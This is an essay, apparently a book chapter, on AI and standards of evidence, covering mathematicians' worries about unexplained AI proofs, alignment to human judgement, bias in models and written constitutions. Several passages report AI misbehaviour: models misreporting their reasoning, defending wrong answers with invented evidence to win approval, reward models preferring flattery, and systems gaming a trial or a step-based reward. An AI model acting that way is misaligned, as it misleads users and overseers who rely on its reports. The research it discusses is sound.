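Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal made this worry public in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which more than 7,000 people signed within a week. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies which treat famous problems as a benchmark may damage that understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea, which others would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it. An AI company can announce a solution without any of this happening.

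Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives a more detailed version of this Goodhart's law argument. He asks what would go wrong if people single-mindedly tried to solve as many open problems as possible. They would produce a lot of wrong proofs, so they should also verify them. Then they would have correct proofs that nobody understands, so they should write them up clearly. But a clear paper achieves little if other mathematicians don't digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result should enter the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI is now fast at the first two of these five stages, producing and verifying proofs, so a backlog of proofs is building up that still need to be written up clearly.

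An online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. Better writing by machines will help but may not be enough. Tao points out that human proofs have useful rough spots, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where the difficulty is. A very polished proof can make the hard step look as easy as the rest.

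Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that he added at a symposium that the speaker should be able to take questions. This is a good test because a speaker who has only memorised the talk won't have prepared answers to questions they haven't heard.

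But it seems too strict as a rule about publishing. A verified theorem is useful even before anyone can explain it. Engineers who need the result can use it, and other people won't waste years trying to disprove it. It would be better to publish such proofs and label them as unexplained, which would also help mathematicians see which ones still need explaining.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it, for reasons he gives in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). Mathematicians range from those who mainly want to understand, and solve problems to that end, to those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers thinks this range has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament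 was wrong.

If he is right, Boge's requirement that a machine's objective should fit the final value of the research is hard to apply even within pure mathematics, since two people working on the same problem may disagree about what the final value is. But Gowers's own story suggests that they need much the same things in practice. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes:

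| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the difference table of the nth powers always ends in a constant row of n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not help him with Fermat, but it helped him understand the topic better when a teacher later covered it. A boy who could ask a chatbot for the proof might never have made the table.

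#### Has understanding always changed?

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects the medallists' objections. He argues that what counts as a proof has changed before, from geometric constructions to symbols to computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is so long that perhaps no individual can absorb all of it. He adds that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody is sad that GPS now does it.

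Mathematicians have long used theorems without understanding the proofs, but usually someone else understands them and can be asked. The experts on finite simple groups could explain the whole classification proof between them. GPS is a poor comparison for a proof that no one understands, because its engineers know exactly how it works. On Hila's view, which applies the standard of justification to communities, all of these cases are fine, but a proof that no one understands is different.

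Proofs and Prompts published Nguyen's reply beside one by M. Levent Doğan, who agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists should have examined their own profession. For decades, universities have judged mathematicians by counting their papers. Doğan argues that mathematicians built that system, so they can hardly complain when machines are very good at producing results. This seems the most useful of the criticisms, because mathematicians can change how they hire and give prizes without anyone's permission, while the medallists can't do much about OpenAI's commercial goals.

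### A certified cure that nobody understands

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) posed a thought experiment that Hullman (2026) recounts in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. An AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, but no human understands how the system found it. How comfortable would you be taking it?

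Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously take a treatment that no one can explain. They are right about the patient. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it would have been cruel to make patients wait for the explanation.

But a certificate provides much less support for a drug than for a theorem. As Lee notes, a formal check shows that a statement follows from its axioms and assumptions. For a drug, the assumptions would have to describe the human body, and Lean can't check whether they are true. Nearly all the evidence would therefore come from the trial, and Hullman observes that the scenario depends on the possibility that the AI system passed by exploiting a weakness in the trial. Suppose the trial measured whether tumours shrank within six months. A system searching for a drug that would pass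 might well find one that shrinks tumours for six months but doesn't help anyone live longer.

Someone who understood the drug might notice this, but so might someone who ran a second trial and counted deaths. Understanding is most valuable in cases that no trial covered, such as when the patient takes another medicine that the trial excluded, or the tumour stops responding. A doctor who knows why the drug works can then make a sensible guess about what to do next, which a doctor who knows only that it worked for most people in the trial can't.

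Hullman argues that understanding matters for accountability. Someone must be answerable for a claim, able to describe what it rests on and to respond when others challenge it. If a paper's authors can't explain its claims and the claims fail, there is nobody to consult. Hullman thinks that people who defend understanding usually go wrong at the start by letting their opponents treat it as a mental state, separate from the cure or the proof, which makes it look like a luxury. Hullman blames the value-free ideal for encouraging people to think that it doesn't matter who makes a claim as long as it is correct.

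This argument is strong for medicine, where things often go wrong after approval, but weaker for mathematics, where a checked proof of the right statement almost never fails. Accountability also requires less than understanding does. The company that sells the mysterious drug could point to the trial as exactly what its claim rests on, and could answer for any harm, without knowing why the drug works. So Thurston and the medallists must want more than accountability.

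#### Insurance, or something people want anyway?

Mathematics helps show that understanding is valuable for more than protection against error. A sound proof removes most of the risk of error, yet mathematicians stay interested in theorems that already have one. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and later mathematicians have found more than two hundred others, though none of these was needed to make the theorem more certain.

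This isn't conclusive evidence that people want understanding for its own sake. Gauss wanted a new proof partly because he was looking for a method that would also work for cubes and fourth powers. Tao similarly says that many applications become possible only once people have fully digested the theory behind them. Even if a machine could answer every mathematical question correctly and for free, people would still need some understanding to know what to ask it.

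People probably want both correct answers and explanations, and how much each matters depends on the case. A cancer patient would give up any amount of explanation for a slightly better chance of survival. Many mathematicians would feel cheated by a list of true statements without explanations, however long the list. A machine that supplies only answers could therefore be well aligned with the patient but badly aligned with these mathematicians.

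### Whether a machine's understanding counts

The three abilities don't require a human, though so far only people have seemed able to understand a proof. One could give an AI system a theorem, remove one of its assumptions, and ask which step of the proof now fails and whether a weaker result survives. Lean could check many of the answers. A system that did this reliably for new theorems, and explained its proofs well enough for others to use them, would pass the test we apply to students.

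There is some evidence that AI systems are getting closer to explaining and understanding the mathematics they produce. In a 2026 trial that Tao describes, experts marked AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and quality of exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one system wrote a solution that needed minor revisions at most. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, conjectures that current models can recombine existing ideas but can't invent some kinds of new concept, such as Alan Turing's idea of treating a clerk following rules as a mathematical object. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the models lack understanding, since most mathematicians understand mathematics without ever having invented such a concept.

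Klowden and Tao ask whether we would simply raise the standard for understanding if machines learned to explain and defend their work convincingly. It would be fairer to keep the standard where it is. We could then say that the machine understands the theorem, in the sense that matters for research, and leave open whether it is conscious. The medallists would still object, because they want *people* to understand. A machine's understanding would help them only if the machine could pass it on.

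Models often misreport how they reached an answer, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. That matters a great deal when someone has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, but it matters less for a theorem, because a mathematical explanation doesn't depend on how the result was found. No matter who draws it, the picture with the L-shaped borders explains why the first n odd numbers add up to a square.

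#### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that chess players didn't already have.

They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if it was new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and teachable. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that showed it and checked whether that version then did better on others.

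They then tried to teach the patterns to four of the world's best grandmasters. Each player first solved a set of positions alone, then studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and finally solved new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better in the last round than in the first. With only four players, the result is encouraging at most, and some of the gain may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle.

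The grandmasters worked out AlphaZero's idea from good examples, without a verbal explanation, and were then tested on whether they could apply it to new positions. Mathematicians could probably learn from machine proofs the same way, by studying several related ones and then trying a variant without help. But this would take time. Schut and colleagues selected a few teachable ideas and had four exceptional players willing to study them, while OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers.

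## Whose standards, and whether human ones are good enough

AlphaZero could learn chess without human standards because the rules determine who has won. Developers have no such rules for deciding how much more weight a ferritin result deserves than a stranger's praise for vitamin drips, so they need another standard, which they usually take from people. They could use at least four human standards, each of which is sometimes wrong.

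If developers copied how people actually reason, they could also copy errors such as the conjunction fallacy. Many people who read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

AI systems could give each user what that user prefers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives the example of someone who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A chatbot that served only this person's curiosity might describe the theory's "evidence" at length and without judgement, making the theory look respectable.

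AI systems could follow the standards of expert communities. Many fields use the 5% limit from the rat trial to decide whether a result is statistically significant. Researchers then often treat a drug that scores 4.9% as effective and one that scores 5.1% as ineffective, although the evidence is almost the same. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) discusses this habit.

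Developers could also aim for the standards people would endorse on reflection. This seems the best of the four options, because someone who thinks about the Linda problem for long enough can see the mistake. But a gambler can think hard about roulette and still conclude that red is due after six blacks. Also, nobody can directly observe what people would endorse on reflection.

### The case against copying behaviour

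Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as a process that uses the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

to change a model. Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, ω is the target, and f and g put the two into comparable form. Alignment is "empirical" if the target is observed human behaviour, and "prescriptive" if it is a set of rules that someone stated in advance. They object to empirical alignment during training, which includes training on human ratings. Their argument runs roughly like this:

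1. Empirical alignment fits a model to a sample of human behaviour.
2. The sample misrepresents the people developers care about, and a bigger sample has the same fault.
3. People's behaviour changes in response to AI systems.
4. Even a perfect record of behaviour would contain mistakes by people's own standards.
5. Training mixes these errors with everything else the model learns, so they are hard to find and remove.
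6. So developers should avoid empirical alignment during training unless it is strictly necessary.

For example, suppose half of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer confident answers and half prefer cautious ones. If 10% of the first half leave ratings and only 5% of the second half do, the developer gets 50 ratings favoring confidence and 25 favoring caution. It would look as if two-thirds of users prefer confident answers, even with a million users. Statisticians can correct for this if they make assumptions about who doesn't respond. Rodemann and colleagues welcome such corrections but count the assumptions as prescriptive.

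The third premise is plausible too. People who read chatbots' answers every day may start to judge new answers against them, so a developer who trains on their ratings would partly be training on the effects of earlier models.

For the fourth premise, Rodemann and colleagues use transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. People agree with the rule but often break it, especially when they have many options. Judgements of likelihood should obey it too. If a doctor thinks iron deficiency is more likely than thyroid disease, thyroid disease more likely than depression, and depression more likely than iron deficiency, no set of probabilities can fit those judgements.

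They recommend a method that prevents such circles. After the doctor's first two answers, a program would infer that iron deficiency is more likely than depression and never ask the doctor to compare them. But if it had started with the second and third comparisons, it would have ranked thyroid disease first and iron deficiency last. The method guarantees a consistent ranking but not a correct one, and it hides the doctor's confusion. It would be better to show the doctor the contradiction and ask again.

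#### The alternatives

Rodemann and colleagues oppose only one of the four combinations in this table.

| | Target: observed behaviour | Target: stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Train on human ratings (opposed) | Train on written principles |
| After training | Inspect what the model learned and correct what people object to | Enforce rules while the model runs |

They support stated rules with an experiment on GPT-2 XL, an old language model, that compared two methods of choosing each next word, DoubleExp and contrastive search. DoubleExp scored higher on similarity to human writing (87.2 to 82.8), while contrastive search scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety (89.7 to 82.2). Human evaluators also favoured contrastive search, with 66% finding its text more coherent and 59% more fluent.

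So imitating how people write isn't always the best way to satisfy readers. But the experiment is an odd argument against relying on observed behaviour, because the evaluators' choices are observed behaviour too.

A defender of learning from behaviour can reply that stated rules cover too little. Transitivity rules out circular rankings, but it doesn't determine how much weight a chatbot should give a ferritin result. People can't write down most of what they know, and models learn much of it by imitation. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on human feedback made the model InstructGPT perform better than larger models, at lower cost. They also say that good axioms can win broad social agreement, but finding out whether they do requires asking people.

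This reply seems right about where a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't show that behaviour should take precedence over a rule people accept when the two conflict. Developers can train a model on what doctors do and still correct it when it ranks diagnosis A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Rodemann and colleagues also consider giving up alignment in some scientific work, because any human target could hide patterns that people haven't noticed. They point out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go without human examples, beat the version that learned from human play, though Go has rules that determine who wins.

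### Which errors models pick up

Models make some of the mistakes found in the texts they learn from. McShane and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all treat results on either side of the 5% significance threshold as different in kind, and do the same at 10%. Giving them principles from the American Statistical Association didn't help and arguably made things worse. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which models' biases were often larger than those of practising doctors.

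Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where such biases come from. They took two small pretrained models and trained each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then tested for 32 biases, including anchoring, which they tested by, for example, mentioning 74% before asking what share of a budget to allocate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This suggests that biases come mainly from pretraining. It doesn't prove that human errors in the pretraining text caused them, because the two models also differed in design.

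Other results don't look like copying of human biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 decision problems covering six biases, and only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. When the same option was described as a gain or as a loss, the models' choices shifted the opposite way from people's. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases. Telling the models to restate the numbers first reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though five is too few to be sure.

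Models also do better than people on problems like Linda's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 made the mistake in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. For five recent models, *OptimismBench* (2026) reports rates of 0% to 10%. But the same models failed about 30% of the time on a test of whether estimates keep moving in the same direction as a cause gets stronger. For example, the estimated risk of lung cancer should keep rising the more someone smokes. Perhaps the models do well on Linda because the puzzle is famous and their training text includes the correction as well as the mistake.

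Human ratings can introduce errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured format such as a list, raters chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average, people slightly disliked the additions (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). The models had evidently learned to reward features that only happened to be common in the answers raters chose.

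Optimising models for human approval can also fail to make their answers more accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the answers more, but the answers were hardly more correct.

### Patterns people can't see

People also miss evidence. Someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people don't notice the change, yet an image classifier labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the classifier is often responding to patterns that really do help tell cats from dogs.

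Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure how strongly picture x shows some pattern. The pattern is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture. Ear shape might score 0.8 and fine texture 0.3. If small changes can lower these scores by 0.2 and 0.5, ear shape still helps (0.6) but texture now misleads (−0.2). Ordinary training uses both patterns, because it rewards only accuracy.

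To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
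|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats. The networks in the bottom row still got many ordinary pictures right, so they must have learned from the invisible alterations.

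Critics objected that correct information leaked in from the first classifier, which had been trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the information could only have leaked through the patterns in the alterations, which is what they were arguing.

The result doesn't explain every such error. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network, from alterations that use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are entangled with visible ones, so people may be able to interpret more of them than it seems.

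#### Knowledge or artefact?

A pattern that predicts well may be an artefact, a regular effect of how an instrument interacts with the world, rather than a fact about cats. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and someone who had never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn had changed. Once people understood the effect, they could use it to measure speed. The classifiers' patterns might be artefacts of this kind, or they might be real features, like the colours in some birds' feathers that other birds can see and most people can't.

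One way to find out is to look for the same pattern with very different networks and cameras. Alterations that fool one network often fool others, so the patterns are not all quirks of a single network. But a fault in the data would affect every network. For example, any good network would detect the difference that the overnight recalibration made to the blood samples.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Should a machine ignore the patterns so that people can understand it? A program might read 850 of 1,000 X-rays correctly from signs people can see, and 900 if it also uses signs they can't. Ignoring the invisible signs would mean 50 more wrong diagnoses, which would be hard to justify to the patients. But if those signs come from the hospital's scanner, the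 advantage could vanish when the hospital buys a new one.

So the program should generally keep the evidence if it holds up on other scanners and other patients, even if no one can see it. The hospital could also run a version that uses only visible signs, and warn the radiologist when the two versions disagree. The case for discarding invisible patterns is stronger when someone has a reason to tamper with the pictures, because tiny changes can reverse what those patterns indicate.

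### When people want different things

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that even one person's epistemic goals can conflict. A student may want to finish an essay tonight and understand the subject by the exam. A chatbot that offers to turn her notes into an essay helps with the first goal but may harm the second. If she wishes, it could instead ask what she thinks of the essay's structure.

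Societies don't have a single set of goals either. Some people want almost unlimited free speech, while others want restrictions on harmful speech. A society might try to protect a shared body of well-supported knowledge, or to include perspectives that its institutions have neglected, such as Indigenous knowledge. Protecting shared knowledge might require central moderation, which is contentious because cultures differ on what counts as evidence and who counts as an authority.

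The paper suggests that people should at least agree on procedures. Even if they can't agree on conclusions, they might still agree that an AI-powered knowledge system should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and outside the control of any single owner. The paper also suggests a few fixed limits, such as refusing to produce content that incites violence. Within those limits, a chatbot would add context and leave the user in control. The person curious about a flat Earth would get the theory along with the reasons scientists reject it.

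Openness to revision is valuable because any standard may be mistaken. A fair procedure can still choose a bad standard, though. A transparent and accountable panel could vote to give testimonials more weight than clinical trials, but the vote wouldn't make vitamin drips cure tiredness. To tell whether a revision is an improvement, people need some standard of evidence as well as a procedure.

### Why fields check claims differently

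Experts also disagree about what it takes to verify a claim, often for good reasons. Mathematicians want a proof because a claim can hold in a great many cases and still be false. George Pólya's 1919 conjecture about prime factors holds for every number from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

Particle physicists can't prove that a particle exists, so they usually announce a discovery only when chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. They need a strict limit because they search in many places. If they used the 5% limit common in medicine and searched 1,000 places with nothing to find, they would expect about 50 false discoveries. A medical trial usually tests one main question, and patients are waiting for the answer. Historians can't rerun the past, so they compare documents and ask who wrote them and why.

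A chatbot should by default use the standard of the field that the question belongs to. It would believe nothing about Julius Caesar if it required mathematical proof in history, and it might have accepted Pólya's conjecture, which is false, if it applied the historians' standard to mathematics. A field's standard can be wrong, as the 5% threshold for statistical significance shows, but a chatbot that departs from it should be able to give a reason that people in the field could assess.

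### Is any standard right for everyone?

Relativists about knowledge think that whether a belief is justified depends on the standards of some community, and that no standard is correct independently of all communities. Sosa (2022), in *Metaepistemology*, contrasts this with realism, the view that facts about who knows what don't depend on anyone's culture or opinions. Differences in standards between fields are weak evidence for relativism, because a physicist who moved into medicine could learn why trials work as they do and agree that the methods suit the subject.

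The philosopher Paul Boghossian attacked what he called Equal Validity, the view that science is only one of many equally valid ways of knowing the world. He defended a strong form of realism, which holds that a single set of principles about justification is correct, that it binds all rational agents, and that people can come to know it. Critics including John MacFarlane, Crispin Wright and Martin Kusch have challenged his case against relativism.

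One can also reject Equal Validity without accepting everything Boghossian says. Sosa describes a weaker realism on which epistemic principles are objective and knowable but differ between possible worlds. For example, trusting your eyes is a good rule in this world but would be a bad one in a world where vision was usually misleading.

If relativism is true, "aligned with the right standard" can only mean aligned with some community's standard. A developer could build one chatbot for cardiologists and another for people who think the Earth is flat, but could call the first better only by some community's standards. The choice of community would then matter a great deal, and no standard independent of all communities could settle it.

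Communities that disagree often share enough to test each other's claims. A common flat-Earth map puts the North Pole in the centre and spreads the southern continents around the edge. On that map, Santiago and Sydney are about 25,700 km apart, compared with about 11,300 km on a globe. Nonstop flights between them take about 13 hours. If the map were right, the planes would have to average nearly 2,000 km/h, more than twice their usual speed. Someone who believes the map but trusts clocks and flies on airliners already accepts most of what this argument needs.

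A determined believer could answer that the airlines lie about their routes, and then that the passengers do too. A relativist may have to say that the believer's own standards justify this answer, while a realist can say the believer is wrong. But both could want a chatbot to begin with the flight times, because the believer can check those.

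## Writing epistemic standards down and testing for them

A developer who has settled on a standard of evidence must write it down precisely enough to train a model on it, then test whether the model meets it. A training program can't score "weigh the evidence properly," though it is good advice. The developer could replace it with a rule that is easy to score, such as "cite at least three papers," but a model can obey that rule by citing three papers that don't support its claim.

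### Five norms for science

Thais and colleagues propose five norms for AI systems used in science:

- Traceability: a chain of inference connects each claim to evidence and earlier knowledge, so that other people can criticise and repeat the work.
- Coherence: a system's outputs agree with one another and with established findings, or point out where they don't.
- Verifiability: people can check the outputs against nature and against what they already know.
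- Calibration: the system's figures for uncertainty are accurate, even when several models work in sequence.
- Intelligibility: scientists can find out what drives a result, how it would change with different inputs, and where it stops applying.

Errors compound when models work in sequence. If three models work one after another, each is right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer will be right only about 73% of the time (0.9³, assuming independent mistakes). A system that reports the last model's 90% confidence as its own is therefore badly calibrated.

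Thais and colleagues consider these norms universal in science but expect each field to apply them differently. Chemists can verify a result by repeating the experiment in another laboratory, while astronomers, who can't repeat a supernova, check whether several independent kinds of observation lead to the same conclusion. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* offers a shorter list for AI agents in general: competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour.

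### Training on a written constitution

Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to train a model on norms like these. Developers write principles in ordinary language, and a model does much of the grading against them. Thais and colleagues want a scientific constitution with principles such as "conclusions should be traceable to evidence and reasoning".

In the first stage, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a principle, and rewrites it. For example, developers might tell the assistant that compared blood samples from sick and healthy people without looking at the processing dates to check its conclusion against the evidence. It might then notice that the dates could also explain its result and add this to its report. The developers would then train it on the rewritten reports. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of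 answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, much as they would use human ratings.

Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is an advantage over human ratings. Thais and colleagues think science suits this method especially well because philosophers and methodologists have already written down most of its norms. One of their sources is Thomas Kuhn's list of scientific values. But Kuhn also argued that two scientists could accept the same list and still choose different theories, because they might apply or rank the values differently. A constitution could similarly leave a judge model free to decide how to apply or rank its principles.

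The method also depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. Criticising a report is often easier than writing one, so an assistant that missed the dates the first time might catch them the second time. If it didn't, training would reward a report that still had the flaw. Thais and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would tell whether a constitution had improved a model's reasoning or only its surface compliance.

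### Rewarding each step

Developers can also reward individual steps of reasoning. A process reward model estimates how likely each step is to be correct. One simple way to score a whole argument is to multiply these estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a chatbot reasons that the woman's haemoglobin is low (0.98), that her ferritin is low (0.97), and that together these point to iron deficiency (0.95). Its score is about 0.90. A chatbot that misreads her ferritin as normal but still concludes that she has iron deficiency might get 0.98, 0.03 and 0.30 for its three steps, for a score of about 0.01. A reward based only on the diagnosis would be the same for both chatbots.

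The best-known evidence that this works comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

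Scientific reasoning is harder to label than math. A program can often check a line of algebra, but it takes an expert to decide whether a causal inference is valid or a stated uncertainty is reasonable. Thais and colleagues suggest using simulators for automatic feedback and possibly learning from peer reviewers' comments. Reviewers' comments seem a weak source, because reviewers usually see a finished paper and not the steps that led to it, so they can't object to details they never saw, such as the processing dates.

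Multiplying the steps' probabilities also penalises long arguments. Twenty steps that are each 98% likely to be correct score 0.67, while five such steps score 0.90. A model trained on this score could learn to leave steps out, which would make its work harder to trace. Developers can adjust for length once they notice the problem.

### When two norms conflict

A constitution with five norms needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and Thais and colleagues do not provide one. For example, traceability can conflict with intelligibility, as in Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is as traceable as an argument can be but far too long to be intelligible.

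A more serious conflict arises when good evidence contradicts accepted theory. In 2011 a team of physicists announced that neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result was too strong to be a statistical fluke, but it contradicted relativity, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued correctly that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize. Most doctors at the time blamed ulcers on stress and acid.

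A system would have been wrong about the ulcers if it always sided with accepted theory, and wrong about the neutrinos if it always sided with the new data.

Bayes' theorem gives a better answer than either. Suppose a physicist starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that neutrinos can outrun light, and thinks a hidden fault would produce a faster-than-light measurement in one experiment out of 1,000. Such a measurement multiplies the odds by at most 1,000, which raises them to no more than 1 to 1,000. A doctor who starts with odds of 1 to 20 that bacteria cause ulcers, and sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if they do than if they don't, should end with odds of 5 to 1 in favour.

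Accepted theory enters this calculation through the starting odds, so calibration already covers much of what is reasonable in a coherence requirement. Counting agreement with textbooks again as a separate virtue would be a mistake. A sensible rule would use calibration to determine how confident a system should be, and coherence only to require that it tell the reader when a result contradicts accepted theory. The wording that Thais and colleagues suggest allows this, since a claim that contradicts accepted theory can satisfy it if the system flags the disagreement.

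The rule doesn't supply the starting odds, though. Many doctors in the 1980s doubted that bacteria could survive in stomach acid. If one of them had started with odds of 1 to 10,000, the same evidence would have raised the odds only to 1 to 100, and the doctor would still have rejected the truth while following the rule.

### The rules that companies and governments already use

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the US government has written a standard of truth into its contracts. The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, and the federal rule.

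| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Take an objective point of view and give more weight to well-supported claims | Sincerely assert only what the model believes | Be truthful, and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first |
| Uncertainty | Express it when it should affect what the user does | Match confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even against official bodies | Acknowledge it when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |
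| Users' own judgement | Don't steer users towards an agenda of the model's own | Encourage independent thinking over reliance on the model | Developers shouldn't build in partisan judgements that users haven't asked for and can't readily see |

Anthropic's rule about truth is a rule about honesty, so the chatbot that sincerely recommended vitamin drips would obey it but break Anthropic's rule about uncertainty. If "truthful" in the federal rule means accurate, the recommendation would violate that rule even if it was sincere.

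Anthropic also differs from the others in explicitly allowing a model to disagree with official scientific and government bodies. This would have helped in the ulcer case, but a model that judges evidence badly will sometimes reject expert advice it should have accepted.

The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome of a question, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Most people would probably agree with this order, but it doesn't determine when a model should answer. That depends on how bad a particular mistake would be, as it did with the café and the two medicines.

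The rules about users' own judgement are the hardest to test. A chatbot could technically follow Anthropic's rule by ending every reply by telling people to make up their own minds, but this would do almost nothing to help them think independently. A better test would measure how well people handle a new question on their own after using the chatbot for a month.

#### What "truth-seeking" means in a contract

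The federal rule began with a July 2025 executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply it when they buy language models. They must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the rule. They may also ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is contradictory. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Vought's instructions expire in December 2027 unless the government extends them.

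These are mostly documentation requirements. A model card may include test scores, but an agency could collect all four required items without learning how often the model answers the agency's own questions correctly.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy applied the rule in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May. The letter repeats the government's definition of truth-seeking, but the clause that contractors sign defines a truth-seeking system differently, as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

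This version leaves out the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. Instead, the contractor must document where the system is less reliable and warn users. This protects someone reading a particular answer less well. The contractor might warn in a manual that the model is weak on recent safety rules, but an engineer who asks about one of those rules needs the warning in the reply.

In other respects the clause goes further than Vought's instructions. Contractors must re-check their systems every year and fix repeated inaccuracies at their own expense. The department can withhold payment from a contractor who doesn't.

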